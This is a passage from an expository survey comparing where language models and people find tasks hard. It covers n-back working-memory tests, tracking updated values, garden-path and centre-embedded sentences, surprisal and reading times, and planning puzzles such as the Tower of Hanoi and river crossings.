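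According to the interference account, attention reaches the right letter, but information about other letters gets mixed into the decision. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models* that models store several letters in overlapping form, and that suppressing some of the information about letters improved performance. Both accounts predict extra errors on lures, so the errors alone can't show which is right.

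Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested the two accounts by looking inside 15 models with between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Each model saw three solved sequences and then a new one of 24 letters, including four lures. The prompt always gave the correct answers for the earlier letters, so a model's own mistakes couldn't lead it into a different task. Performance fell as *n* rose:

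| *n* | Median *d*′ of the 15 models | *d*′ of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.57 | 4.28 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 2.42 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 1.15 |

With the threshold from the ChatGPT study, the median model would have a working-memory capacity of about four. That is also Cowan's estimate for humans, but the rest of Gong's evidence suggests that the models had not lost any letters.

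On 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of the lures that were one place off, but to only 4% of other non-matches. Gong then examined misses, which are real matches that a model failed to report, by measuring the five attention heads (separate copies of the attention mechanism) that mattered most for the task. If imprecise attention caused the misses, these heads should have attended to the wrong place. In the median model, they did so in only 16% of misses on 2-back, 7% on 3-back and 8% on 4-back. In the other misses, the heads sometimes attended to the right letter but passed on the wrong answer, and sometimes passed on the right answer, which the model then lost in later processing.

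In more than 90% of false alarms on lures, by contrast, a neighbouring position got more attention than the correct one, as the precision account predicts. Gong attributes this to the heads searching for a letter rather than a position. If the current letter is K, they attend to an earlier K, and on a lure trial that K is in the wrong place. This is plausible, but it weakens the evidence from the misses. On a real match the earlier K is in the right place, so heads that search for the letter will find it even if they don't use position.

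Still, the models had the information they needed to reject the lures. Gong trained a simple classifier to tell real matches from lures using a model's internal activity. On the 2-back task, the classifier identified a median of 95% of the lures that the models had mistaken for matches.

Gong also intervened in the models' processing. Sharpening the attention of the most important heads raised *d*′ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information about which letter stood in each of the other positions raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of the 43 combinations of model and *n*. False alarms fell from 23% to 9%, while hits barely changed. Removing the same amount of randomly chosen information made almost no difference. With half of the information about the other letters removed, Qwen2.5-14B reached a *d*′ of 3.38 on 3-back, higher than its score on 2-back without the intervention.

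These results favour interference, but they don't fully resolve Hu and Lewis's objection. The experimenter has to know which letter is right to blur all the others, so the intervention does part of the task for the model. It would also help a model that answered "match" whenever a letter had appeared recently. Gong checked whether models were following a different rule and found that *n*-back fitted their answers better than any other distance in 76 of 90 cases, but the check only covered rules with a single fixed distance. In the 14 models for which the paper lists hit rates, the median on 2-back was 87.5%, less than ten percentage points above the 79% for nearby lures. A model that mostly looked for recent repeats would produce similar figures.

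### The same decline with and without a storage limit

Whichever explanation is right, a lack of storage didn't cause the models' failures. But a storage limit can produce the same pattern. Gong also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that can't go back to its input and has to compress everything it has seen into a fixed set of numbers. With 512 numbers, it solved every version of the task, but with 32, its *d*′ fell from 8.2 on 1-back to 1.8 on 6-back. So a decline with load isn't enough to identify its cause, in models or in people. Some psychologists explain the human limit by interference too.

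Attention does not make the limit inevitable either. Xiong and colleagues trained a tiny two-layer model to do the task perfectly, and Gong's two-layer models showed no decline up to 6-back when they had a suitable way of representing position. The limit in the larger models seems to come from what they learn from training on ordinary text.

Wang and colleagues imposed a storage limit on language models by making them summarise what they had seen in a four-entry memory, based on Cowan's estimate of human working-memory capacity, and answer from that memory alone. The limit made the models' scores, but not their errors, more like people's. On digit lists, the models often left off the end, which people rarely did.

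*Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory* (2025) makes a more basic objection to n-back. All the letters stay in the input, so the model can look up the answer, whereas a person has to remember it. The paper instead tested whether 17 models could retain information that was not in the text, for example in a number-guessing game, and found little evidence that they could. On this view, n-back measures how well a model uses its input, and calling the result memory would be misleading.

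Gong's findings may not apply to current systems, because the models were small and answered immediately, without reasoning tokens. The largest, Qwen2.5-14B, was also an exception. Its attention was off target in 68% of misses on 2-back and 51% on 3-back, although the heads Gong measured also mattered less to its answers. But blurring the other letters helped larger models more, so interference did not decrease with size within this range.

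### What interference predicts outside n-back

Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure as 120, then 128, then 125, and someone asks for the current value. A person only has to remember the latest reading, so the load stays the same however many readings there are. A model has all of them in its input. If interference from the old readings causes its errors, it should do worse as they accumulate, and its wrong answers should be old readings rather than invented numbers.

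Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested this by giving models lists that repeatedly updated the values of up to 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and asking for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the number of updates. It also fell when they kept the input length constant, so length alone was not the cause. Most errors were earlier values of the same category, and telling the models to ignore earlier values hardly helped.

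Wang and Sun add that people do well at such tasks, and that more old information stops lowering their performance after a certain point. But few people could track 46 current values without notes, since that is more than ten times Cowan's limit. A test with two or three categories and many updates would separate people from models more clearly, because a person would have only two or three values to remember at a time.

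Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used the same kind of list but asked for either the first or the latest value. Across 39 models, accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% when each category had 3 values to 3% when it had 300, while accuracy on the first value fell from the same level to 25%. Every model did worse overall on the latest value. People tend to show the opposite pattern when they learn pairs of items, because new pairs usually disrupt the memory of old ones more than the reverse. Someone judging by human difficulty would therefore probably expect models to do worse on the first value.

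When models got the latest value wrong, 56.1% of their errors were other values from the same category, 42.5% were failures to give any value, and only 0.2% were values that had not appeared in the list. The same-category errors are hard to spot because those values were correct at some point.

The models differed greatly, though. On a summary score for the latest value, Claude 4.5 Opus got about 91% of the maximum, GPT-5 about half, and OpenAI's o1 12%, even though o1 was almost perfect on first values. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, also stress differences between models and conclude that modern systems can avoid much of this interference.

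### Newer models

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were nearly perfect on all ten memory tasks in the study by Wang and colleagues, including n-back up to 3-back. This shows that load no longer matters for these models at the levels where people begin to struggle, but it doesn't show what would happen at 10-back. Even the much smaller Qwen3-8B did almost as well. De Langis and colleagues measured accuracies of only 68% to 89% on 2-back for six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The two studies tested different models, but how the researchers presented the task may also have mattered.

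Results on repeating digits backwards are also mixed. People can reverse about five digits. When de Langis and colleagues gave models 15 digits to reverse, success rates ranged from 0% (Qwen2-7B) to 83% (Llama 3.1 70B), although all the models could repeat far longer lists forwards. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports that 15 frontier models were nearly perfect forwards but that their accuracy fell sharply backwards, and attributes this to interference while the model manipulates the digits. Wang and colleagues found nearly perfect performance in both directions. Both findings could be right if the models that did poorly had to reverse longer lists.

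Recent models fail most clearly at counting. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models strings of identical items, such as the letter "a" separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items, the highest was 627, and Claude Fable 5's was 317. Accuracy stayed close to perfect up to a model's capacity and then collapsed. From the earliest models to the latest, the median capacity grew only 1.6-fold, while the amount of text models can take in grew about 80-fold.

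A theory based on working-memory load would not predict failures at counting letters. Someone counting letters on a page only has to remember a running total and their place, which they can mark with a pencil, so their main difficulty is boredom.

Reasoning tokens did not help the typical model in this task either. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off, and the median change in capacity was zero, although reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median case. They suggest that a model can write down "40 so far" but can't tie that note to a particular place in the string because all the items look the same. Reasoning did help models track objects as they changed places, a task in which each object has a name that the model can write down and find again.

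## Hard sentences: memory load compared with misreading

A sentence can be hard because the reader has to keep too much of it in mind, or because it first suggests the wrong meaning. Language models have direct access to every earlier word, so memory load should cause them fewer errors than it causes people. That access helps less with a misreading, because the model must first detect the mistake. If so, a theory of human difficulty based on misreading should predict model failures better than one based on memory.

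### Two ways a sentence can defeat a reader

"The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat" overloads memory, like the earlier sentence about the clown. It has double centre-embedding, which means that one clause sits in the middle of another, which sits in the middle of a third. The three verbs come together at the end, and the reader has to match them to the nouns in reverse order: the student liked the teacher, the teacher called the man, and the man sat. A reader who has lost track of one of the people can't work out who called whom. Nothing in the sentence is misleading, and the same facts are easy to follow in "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". Linguists have attributed the difficulty to limited working memory since the 1960s, as *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) recounts.

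A garden-path sentence leads the reader to a wrong interpretation instead. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", readers tend to take "the deer" as what the man hunted, which leaves the next word, "ran", without a subject. To repair the sentence, the reader has to detach "the deer" from "hunted" and make it the subject of "ran". The repaired sentence doesn't specify what the man hunted, but many people still believe it was the deer. A comma after "hunted" would prevent the mistake.

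### People and models on seven structures

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) tested people and 31 language models on seven difficult structures, with 24 to 45 sentences each. They paired every sentence with a version that avoided the difficulty, and asked a question about its meaning.

Four of the structures were garden paths. The others were double centre-embedding, sentences with two similar nouns that a reader might confuse, and "depth-charge" sentences such as "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". That sentence literally means that people can ignore any head injury, but most readers take it to mean the opposite, which makes more sense.

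The human participants saw two words per second, one at a time, and couldn't go back. They had five seconds to answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. Each person answered only one test question, so nobody could get used to the sentences. The models had the whole sentence in their input and no time limit.

The table gives one example of each structure and the percentage of correct answers. GPT-5 always reasons before answering, so the researchers compared low and high reasoning effort instead of switching reasoning off.

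| Hard sentence | Question (correct answer) | People | GPT-5, low effort | GPT-5, low effort, easy version | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | Did the man hunt the deer? (No) | 13.3 | 32 | 27 | 87 |
| The complex houses married soldiers. | Are there complex houses? (No) | 18.5 | 45 | 80 | 81 |
| The policeman saw the lights were off. | Did the policeman see the lights? (No) | 29.7 | 45 | 53 | 92 |
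| The chef hired last month worked overtime. | Did the chef hire someone? (No) | 41.7 | 65 | 98 | 94 |
| No head injury is too trivial to be ignored. | Can you ignore head injuries? (Yes) | 28.0 | 83 | 94 | 82 |
| The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat. | Who did the student like? (The teacher) | 32.3 | 98 | 95 | 98 |
| The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain. | Did the barber climb the mountain? (No) | 36.9 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

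People averaged 28.3% overall and did only slightly worse on garden paths (25.8%) than on the other structures (32.4%). GPT-5 at low effort scored 93.7% on the other structures but 46.8% on garden paths. It never confused the banker with the barber, although similar letters interfered with one another in the much smaller models Gong tested on n-back.

Human scores alone can't distinguish the two theories, because people fail both kinds of sentence about equally often. Model scores can, especially when compared with scores on the easy versions. Among Meta's Llama models, the smallest (one billion parameters) got 33% of the double centre-embedded sentences right and 83% of their easy versions. The largest (90 billion) got 88% and 80%, so the embedding no longer made the sentences harder. With garden paths like the one about the chef, the gap between the hard and easy versions was wider for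 the larger model. The small model did badly on both versions (32% and 34%), while the large one got 39% of the hard versions and 87% of the easy ones right, so it could understand most of the plain sentences but still misread most of the misleading ones.

Amouyal and colleagues conjecture that models have more working memory than people but share their trouble with discarding a wrong interpretation.

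### How clean the contrast is

GPT-5's scores on the easy versions suggest that many of its errors on garden-path sentences had a cause other than the misleading structure. It scored only 27% on sentences like "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted", which aren't ambiguous. Its errors there may come from inferring that the man was hunting the deer, as people did (they scored 19.1%). Across the four garden-path types it averaged 64.5% on the easy versions, so up to two thirds of its errors on the hard versions may have had nothing to do with the misleading structure. The structure had a clear effect on the sentences about the soldiers and the chef, where GPT-5 scored 35 and 33 points lower on the hard versions.

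Depth-charge sentences make the distinction even less clear. Amouyal and colleagues group them with the structures that load memory, but people who get them wrong have usually settled on a plausible misreading. Several models did the same. GPT-4o scored 32% on these sentences and 78% on the easy versions. Perhaps models fail mainly when grammar or common sense makes a wrong answer plausible. That would also explain the errors about the deer when the sentence was unambiguous.

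The test of memory load was also lenient, because the question about a double centre-embedded sentence always concerned the innermost clause, where the relevant words, such as "the teacher that the student liked", appear together. A model can answer it without working out who called the man. The linguist Daniel Hardt provided better evidence by testing models on one to four levels of embedding, as *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes. According to Amouyal and colleagues, Hardt's models were almost perfect once they had seen examples.

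The procedure added to the memory load for people, who had to answer without being able to reread the sentence. The way the researchers presented the sentences therefore probably explains some of the gap between people and models on the memory-heavy ones.

More reasoning removed most of the gap between GPT-5's scores on garden paths and on the other structures. At high effort, it averaged 88.5% on garden paths and 93.0% on the others. GPT-5 is no longer current, and newer models may need less reasoning to avoid these mistakes. Reasoning had mixed effects on Qwen 8B, which lost 27 points on sentences like the one about the deer but gained 23 on those like the one about the chef.

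Reasoning helped several small models with double centre-embedding. Qwen 4B gained 33 points and a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gained 61. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* argues that there is no reason to expect more time to change how models deal with such sentences. These gains count against that argument, because reasoning tokens give a model something like extra time.

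### What a misreading leaves behind in a model

A language model processes text from left to right and doesn't revise what it has already computed. By the time it reaches "ran", it has processed "the deer" as the object of "hunted", and that representation remains available as it processes the rest of the text. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tested whether this representation affects later text.

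Ding showed 24 open models a garden-path sentence, such as one that at first seems to say a man hunted a deer. The beginning of a new sentence followed, such as "While the nurse washed". After the garden path, the models more strongly preferred continuations in which the nurse washed somebody or something. The effect was about three quarters as large as after a sentence in which the man did hunt the deer. Ding controlled for the missing comma and the choice of verb, since a model might otherwise just be copying the punctuation.

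To locate the cause, Ding replaced the models' representation of "the deer" with one from a version of the sentence in which a comma makes clear that the deer is not the object. This reduced the effect to 37% of its original size on average, and to almost nothing in the two largest models tested. Replacing the representation of "ran into the woods" left the effect intact. The abandoned reading therefore persists in the model's representation of the words before the contradiction.

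It is less certain whether this causes wrong answers. Without the comma, the models answered much more often that the man hunted the deer, so plausibility alone can't explain the error. But the sentences that produced the most wrong answers were not the ones that most affected later text.

A similar problem arises with explicit corrections. Ding gave models statements like "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of nine models, the old day still biased later predictions in its favour. Deleting a mistake from a model's input should therefore work better than adding a correction after it.

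### The match in the order of difficulty

Amouyal and colleagues also ranked the seven structures by accuracy for people and for each model, then compared the rankings. In most of the open model families, larger models had a higher rank correlation with people. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest correlation, 0.93.

This is weak evidence that stronger models find the same things hard as people do. There are only seven structures, and human accuracy on four of them lies between 28.0% and 36.9%. Most structures have roughly 400 human answers, so chance could easily change the order of those four. If people had scored 4.4 points lower on double centre-embedding, o4-mini's coefficient would have been 0.82. Its actual coefficient is also the best among 31 models, so it is probably partly due to luck.

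At low effort, o3 and GPT-5 had higher overall accuracy but matched the human order less well, with coefficients of 0.75 and about 0.68, calculated from their scores. o4-mini matched the order closely, but it scored 99% on the sentences with similar nouns, where people scored 36.9%.

### Surprisal and reading times

Comprehension questions reveal only whether a reader ended up with the right meaning. Reading times show where in the sentence the difficulty arose, and researchers can compare them with how unexpected each word was to a model. They measure this with surprisal:

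surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

According to surprisal theory, which John Hale and Roger Levy developed in the 2000s, the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal, a measure of how improbable the word was. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers can't directly observe what human readers expect, so they use a language model's probabilities instead. If these probabilities predict reading effort well, the model's expectations resemble people's, but that doesn't mean the model will misunderstand the sentences that slow people down.

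Larger language models predict text better, but *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) found that their surprisal fits human reading times worse. The study compared 17 models from three families with the reading times of 181 people who read stories and 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family the smallest model fitted best, and the fit got worse as size increased. The larger models predicted nouns, adjectives and especially names too well to match human reading times. After "Elvis", for example, a large model assigns almost no surprisal to "Presley", but a person still needs time to read it.

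A follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), attributed the poorer fit mainly to the amount of training text. Most models of the sizes now in use fitted best after training on about two billion tokens, and then their predictions moved further from human expectations. The effect persists when researchers remove the test passages from the training data, according to the review in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), so it isn't caused by models having already seen those passages.

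*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that people's reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Readers usually spend less than a quarter of a second on a word, which may be too short to take the whole context into account. Michaelov and Levy tracked models through training and found that the models generally fit reading times best when their predictions were closest to these statistics. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) also found that a word's overall frequency predicts reading times better than its surprisal in context.

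Larger models may still contain humanlike expectations. A model computes its prediction in a series of layers, and earlier studies had used only the final one. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues, 2025) extracted predictions from the intermediate layers. In larger models, some of these predictions fitted human data at least as well as those of small models.

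Standard language models greatly underpredict how much garden-path sentences slow readers down. In sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained calm", people take over 300 milliseconds longer to read the words that reveal their initial misreading than they do in a version with "who was fed". GPT-2's surprisal at those words is only about 4 bits higher, which predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds at the ordinary-text rate of roughly 2 milliseconds per bit.

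Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested whether models underestimate reading delays because they keep more interpretations open than people can. They used models that track grammatical structure explicitly and limited them to as few as one interpretation at a time. The predicted delays grew but stayed far too small, even when the researchers excluded the correct interpretation. They concluded that people probably need extra time to rebuild the sentence, which surprisal doesn't capture.

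Kuribayashi, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Alignment Between Language Model Layers and Human Sentence Processing*, found that every layer of all 19 models they tested also underestimated the human delays on garden-path sentences. Later layers came closer than earlier ones, although earlier layers had fitted ordinary reading better.

Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, showed that the gap can be narrowed by training the smallest GPT-2 model further on human reading times for garden-path sentences. On sentences the model had not seen, the share of the human delay that its surprisal accounted for rose from 7–19% to 73–83%, depending on the type of garden path. They also warn that researchers who are free to train a model in any way might be able to fit almost any pattern of reading times, which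 would make surprisal theory impossible to refute.

The same method was much worse at predicting a delay that psychologists usually attribute to memory. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator", probably because they have to retrieve "the reporter" from further back. Before the extra training, the models' surprisal predicted faster reading in the first phrase, where the verb comes later and the reader has more context from which to guess it. After the training, the best model accounted for only 22% of the human delay.

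## Search depth and solution length in puzzles

Many puzzles are hard because the solver has to choose a series of moves, and a bad early choice can ruin everything after it, whereas a hard sentence overloads or misleads a reader within a few words. Researchers have several measures of this kind of puzzle difficulty, which are easy to confuse because they often rise together as a puzzle gets bigger.

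### Length, branching, size and depth

Solution length is the smallest number of moves that solves a puzzle. The branching factor is the number of moves a solver can choose from at each point, and the size of the search space is the number of positions the puzzle can be in. Search depth is how many moves ahead a solver must look to choose the right move. *Planning Following Stroke* (Andrews, Halford and colleagues, 2014) measures it as the number of preparatory moves a solver has to consider before the first move that puts a piece in its final place.

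The Tower of Hanoi has long solutions but needs little search. It has three pegs and a stack of *N* disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver moves the *N* − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, and then moves the others back on top. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the solution takes 2^*N* − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. But a simple rule generates all these moves. The solver moves the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and in between makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone.

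River-crossing puzzles can have much shorter solutions than the Tower of Hanoi and still need more search. In one version, three actors and their three agents must cross a river in a boat that holds two people. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The shortest solution takes 11 crossings. Six people and a boat can be in at most 2⁷ = 128 arrangements, fewer than the 3⁵ = 243 positions of a five-disk Hanoi. Yet there are 21 ways to load the boat for the first crossing, of which only nine are safe. Three of those nine achieve nothing, because an actor who crosses alone has to row straight back. On the sixth crossing, two people have to return together, which looks like a step backward.

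Search depth also depends on what the solver knows. In the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, the largest disk is the first to reach its final place, after 15 preparatory moves, so the psychologists count the search depth as 15. But someone who knows the rule for solving the puzzle doesn't have to look ahead.

### People on the Tower of London

The Tower of London is a planning test with coloured disks on three poles of different heights. Participants must copy a target arrangement in a specified number of moves. Suppose a yellow disk sits on a white one on the first pole, and a blue disk sits on a black one on the third. The target has yellow on the first pole, black on top of white on the second, and blue on the third. The solver moves yellow out of the way, puts white in its final place, moves yellow back, moves blue out of the way, places black and moves blue back. The solution length is six,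 but the search depth is one because only one preparatory move is needed before white can go to its final place.

Andrews and colleagues scored 15 four-disk problems for solution length, search depth and relational complexity. They gave the problems to 83 adults with an average age of about 66, 43 of whom had had a stroke.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with planning time |
|---|---|---|
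| Solution length | −0.90 | 0.81 |
| Search depth | −0.89 | 0.84 |
| Relational complexity | −0.71 | 0.61 |

Participants who had not had a stroke earned 96% of the available points on problems with a search depth of zero, 81% at a depth of one or two, and 26% at a depth of three or five. These results probably exaggerate the effect of search depth. Everyone received the problems in the same order, with the harder ones towards the end, and testing stopped once a participant had failed two in a row, so some people never attempted the hardest problems.

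The experiment also can't show which measure matters, because problems with longer solutions tended to have greater search depth and relational complexity too. Together the three measures accounted for 88% of the variation in accuracy, including 73% that they shared. Solution length accounted for another 8% by itself, search depth for 7%, and relational complexity for almost nothing. Andrews and colleagues point out that solution length and search depth apply only to this kind of task, so neither measure can show whether a Tower of London problem is harder than, say, a number grid. They argue that relational complexity can be used to compare difficulty across different kinds of task.

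### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, is the best-known test of these measures on language models. It used four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. Two were the Tower of Hanoi and the river crossing. The third was Checker Jumping, in which *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a row with one empty space. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In the fourth, Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, and the solution length grows roughly in proportion to the number of blocks. A simulator checked every move. One illegal move meant failure, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

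Accuracy fell as each puzzle grew, and beyond a certain size it was close to zero for every model, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models wrote more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to write fewer near that size, even though they were well below their token limits.

Longer solutions went with lower accuracy within a puzzle, but not between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed the 11-move river crossing, making its first mistake after about four moves. On a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, it often made around 100 correct moves before going wrong. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contained few of the larger river crossings, but they didn't test this.

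Giving the models a solution procedure hardly helped. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a method rather than finding one. The result for Checker Jumping is less informative because the supplied procedure, trying moves and backtracking from dead ends, still required the models to search.

### The objections and a replication

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the experiments had mistaken practical limits for failures of reasoning. Some outputs broke off with remarks such as "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, an eight-disk solution takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models had 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues added in a revised version of their paper that the first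 wrong move on eight disks typically came after 40 to 50 of the 255 moves, whereas a model that stopped early to save space would have left a correct but unfinished list.

The second objection invalidated part of the data. River crossings with six or more pairs are impossible in a boat that holds three people, so some of the puzzles the models failed had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from the revised version. But the crossing with three pairs does have a solution, so the contrast with the 31-move Hanoi still holds.

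Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always succeeded, although there were few trials. Such programs appear in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised one. Even so, the models could supply a correct method for a puzzle far larger than those whose moves they failed to list.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested the first two objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro in July 2025. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, continuing each time from the position reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. This rules out output length as the main cause, but eight disks require 255 correct moves, so a small risk of error on each move could add up. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often repeating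 the same positions without breaking a rule.

Gemini did far better on solvable river crossings than the Apple results would suggest. It had little trouble with two-person boats, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed with three pairs and a boat that size. Gemini also reliably solved a crossing with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. The hardest case was between these in size, with five pairs and a three-person boat.

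The size of the boat explains much of this pattern. If it holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, repeating this until everyone is across. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 trips, but the solver doesn't have to check for unsafe groups because nobody is separated from their agent. A boat that holds three can't carry two pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and work out who can safely wait with whom.

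| Puzzle | Moves | Positions, at most | Possible first moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 5 disks | 31 | 243 | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly perfect |
| Hanoi, 8 disks | 255 | 6,561 | 2 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed |
| Crossing, 3 pairs, boat for 2 | 11 | 128 | 21 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed |
| Crossing, 100 pairs, boat for 4 | About 200 | 3 × 10⁶⁰ | 66 million | Gemini 2.5 Pro reliable |

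The first-move counts for the crossings include unsafe loads. The last puzzle should be by far the hardest if difficulty depends on either the size of the search space or the number of first moves.

### How errors compound

If a solver gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of completing *L* moves without a mistake is *p*^*L*. At 99% reliability per move, a solver completes 11 moves 90% of the time, 31 moves 73% of the time and 255 moves 8% of the time. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi can therefore fall sharply between five disks (31 moves) and eight disks (255 moves) even if no single move becomes harder.

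The same calculation shows that length can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the river crossing. Suppose "nearly perfect" on the 31-move Hanoi means 95%. That requires about 99.8% reliability per move, which would give 98% accuracy on an 11-move puzzle. Accuracy as low as 5% on 11 moves would require reliability of about 76% per move. The risk of error per move must have been over 100 times higher in the river crossing than in the Hanoi.

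A constant risk per move doesn't fit the Tower of Hanoi well either. A model that solves five disks 95% of the time should still solve eight disks 66% of the time, but the models in Apple's experiments were close to zero by then. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long, repetitive task, and that the model produces a wrong token once their sum crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: *r*, a rate of noise, and *q*, roughly the number of directions in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. When *q* is 2, it simplifies to

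accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. The table compares this with a constant risk per move, with both set to give 95% at five disks and with the number of moves as *c*.

| Disks | Moves | Constant risk per move | Accumulating inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 95% | 95% |
| 6 | 63 | 90% | 52% |
| 7 | 127 | 81% | 16% |
| 8 | 255 | 66% | 4% |

These illustrative figures show that a sudden collapse doesn't have to mean the model has switched to a different way of working. Raju and Netrapalli tested their formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It generally fitted well, with some systematic deviations and one complete failure. The formula is also consistent with a check by Shojaee and colleagues, in which DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always picked its most probable token. Randomness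 in picking tokens was therefore not the main cause, but inaccuracies in the underlying computation could be.

The formula doesn't solve the problem of comparing puzzles, because *r* and *q* vary with the model and the prompt. A researcher has to estimate them from a model's results on a task before using them to predict the model's accuracy at other lengths.

### Tests with the position in view

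A model that writes out a whole Tower of Hanoi solution has to keep track of where every disk is. Su, Marques and colleagues (October 2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, removed this requirement. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time in a simulated puzzle that blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Two moves are legal when all the disks are on one peg, and three are legal otherwise.

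In the interactive version of the Tower of Hanoi, where the models moved step by step, they collapsed at smaller sizes than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They often returned to earlier positions and then repeated the moves they had made from there. They could always see the current position, so losing track of the disks can't explain this. Su and colleagues raise the possibility that models can partly recite familiar Hanoi solutions when they write them in one go. Moving step by step may disrupt the recitation, and after one wrong turn the model is in a position that rarely appears in published solutions. The evidence is thin, though, because Su and colleagues ran each test only once and the interactive version didn't use the models with extended reasoning.

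Showing people the current position should reduce the load on their working memory and make planning easier. If the same display makes a model do worse, a measure based only on the puzzle can't predict that effect, because the display doesn't change the solution length or the search space.

### Newer models reverse the order

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle, each at five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro remained reliable on river crossings as they got harder but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level 4. DeepSeek V3.2 solved that level of Hanoi but was among the models that often failed river crossings from level 2 onwards. No single ranking of these puzzles by difficulty could fit both models. The study recorded only one outcome per model and level, so luck may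 have affected individual results, but the contrast matches the earlier difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Utsho and colleagues' results for Rubik's Cube show that the size of the search space can matter little. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, but all six models solved the first three levels, and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6. The levels differed in how many turns scrambled the cube, not in how many positions were possible. The prompt also listed the turns, so a model could solve the cube by undoing them in reverse order, which requires care but no search.

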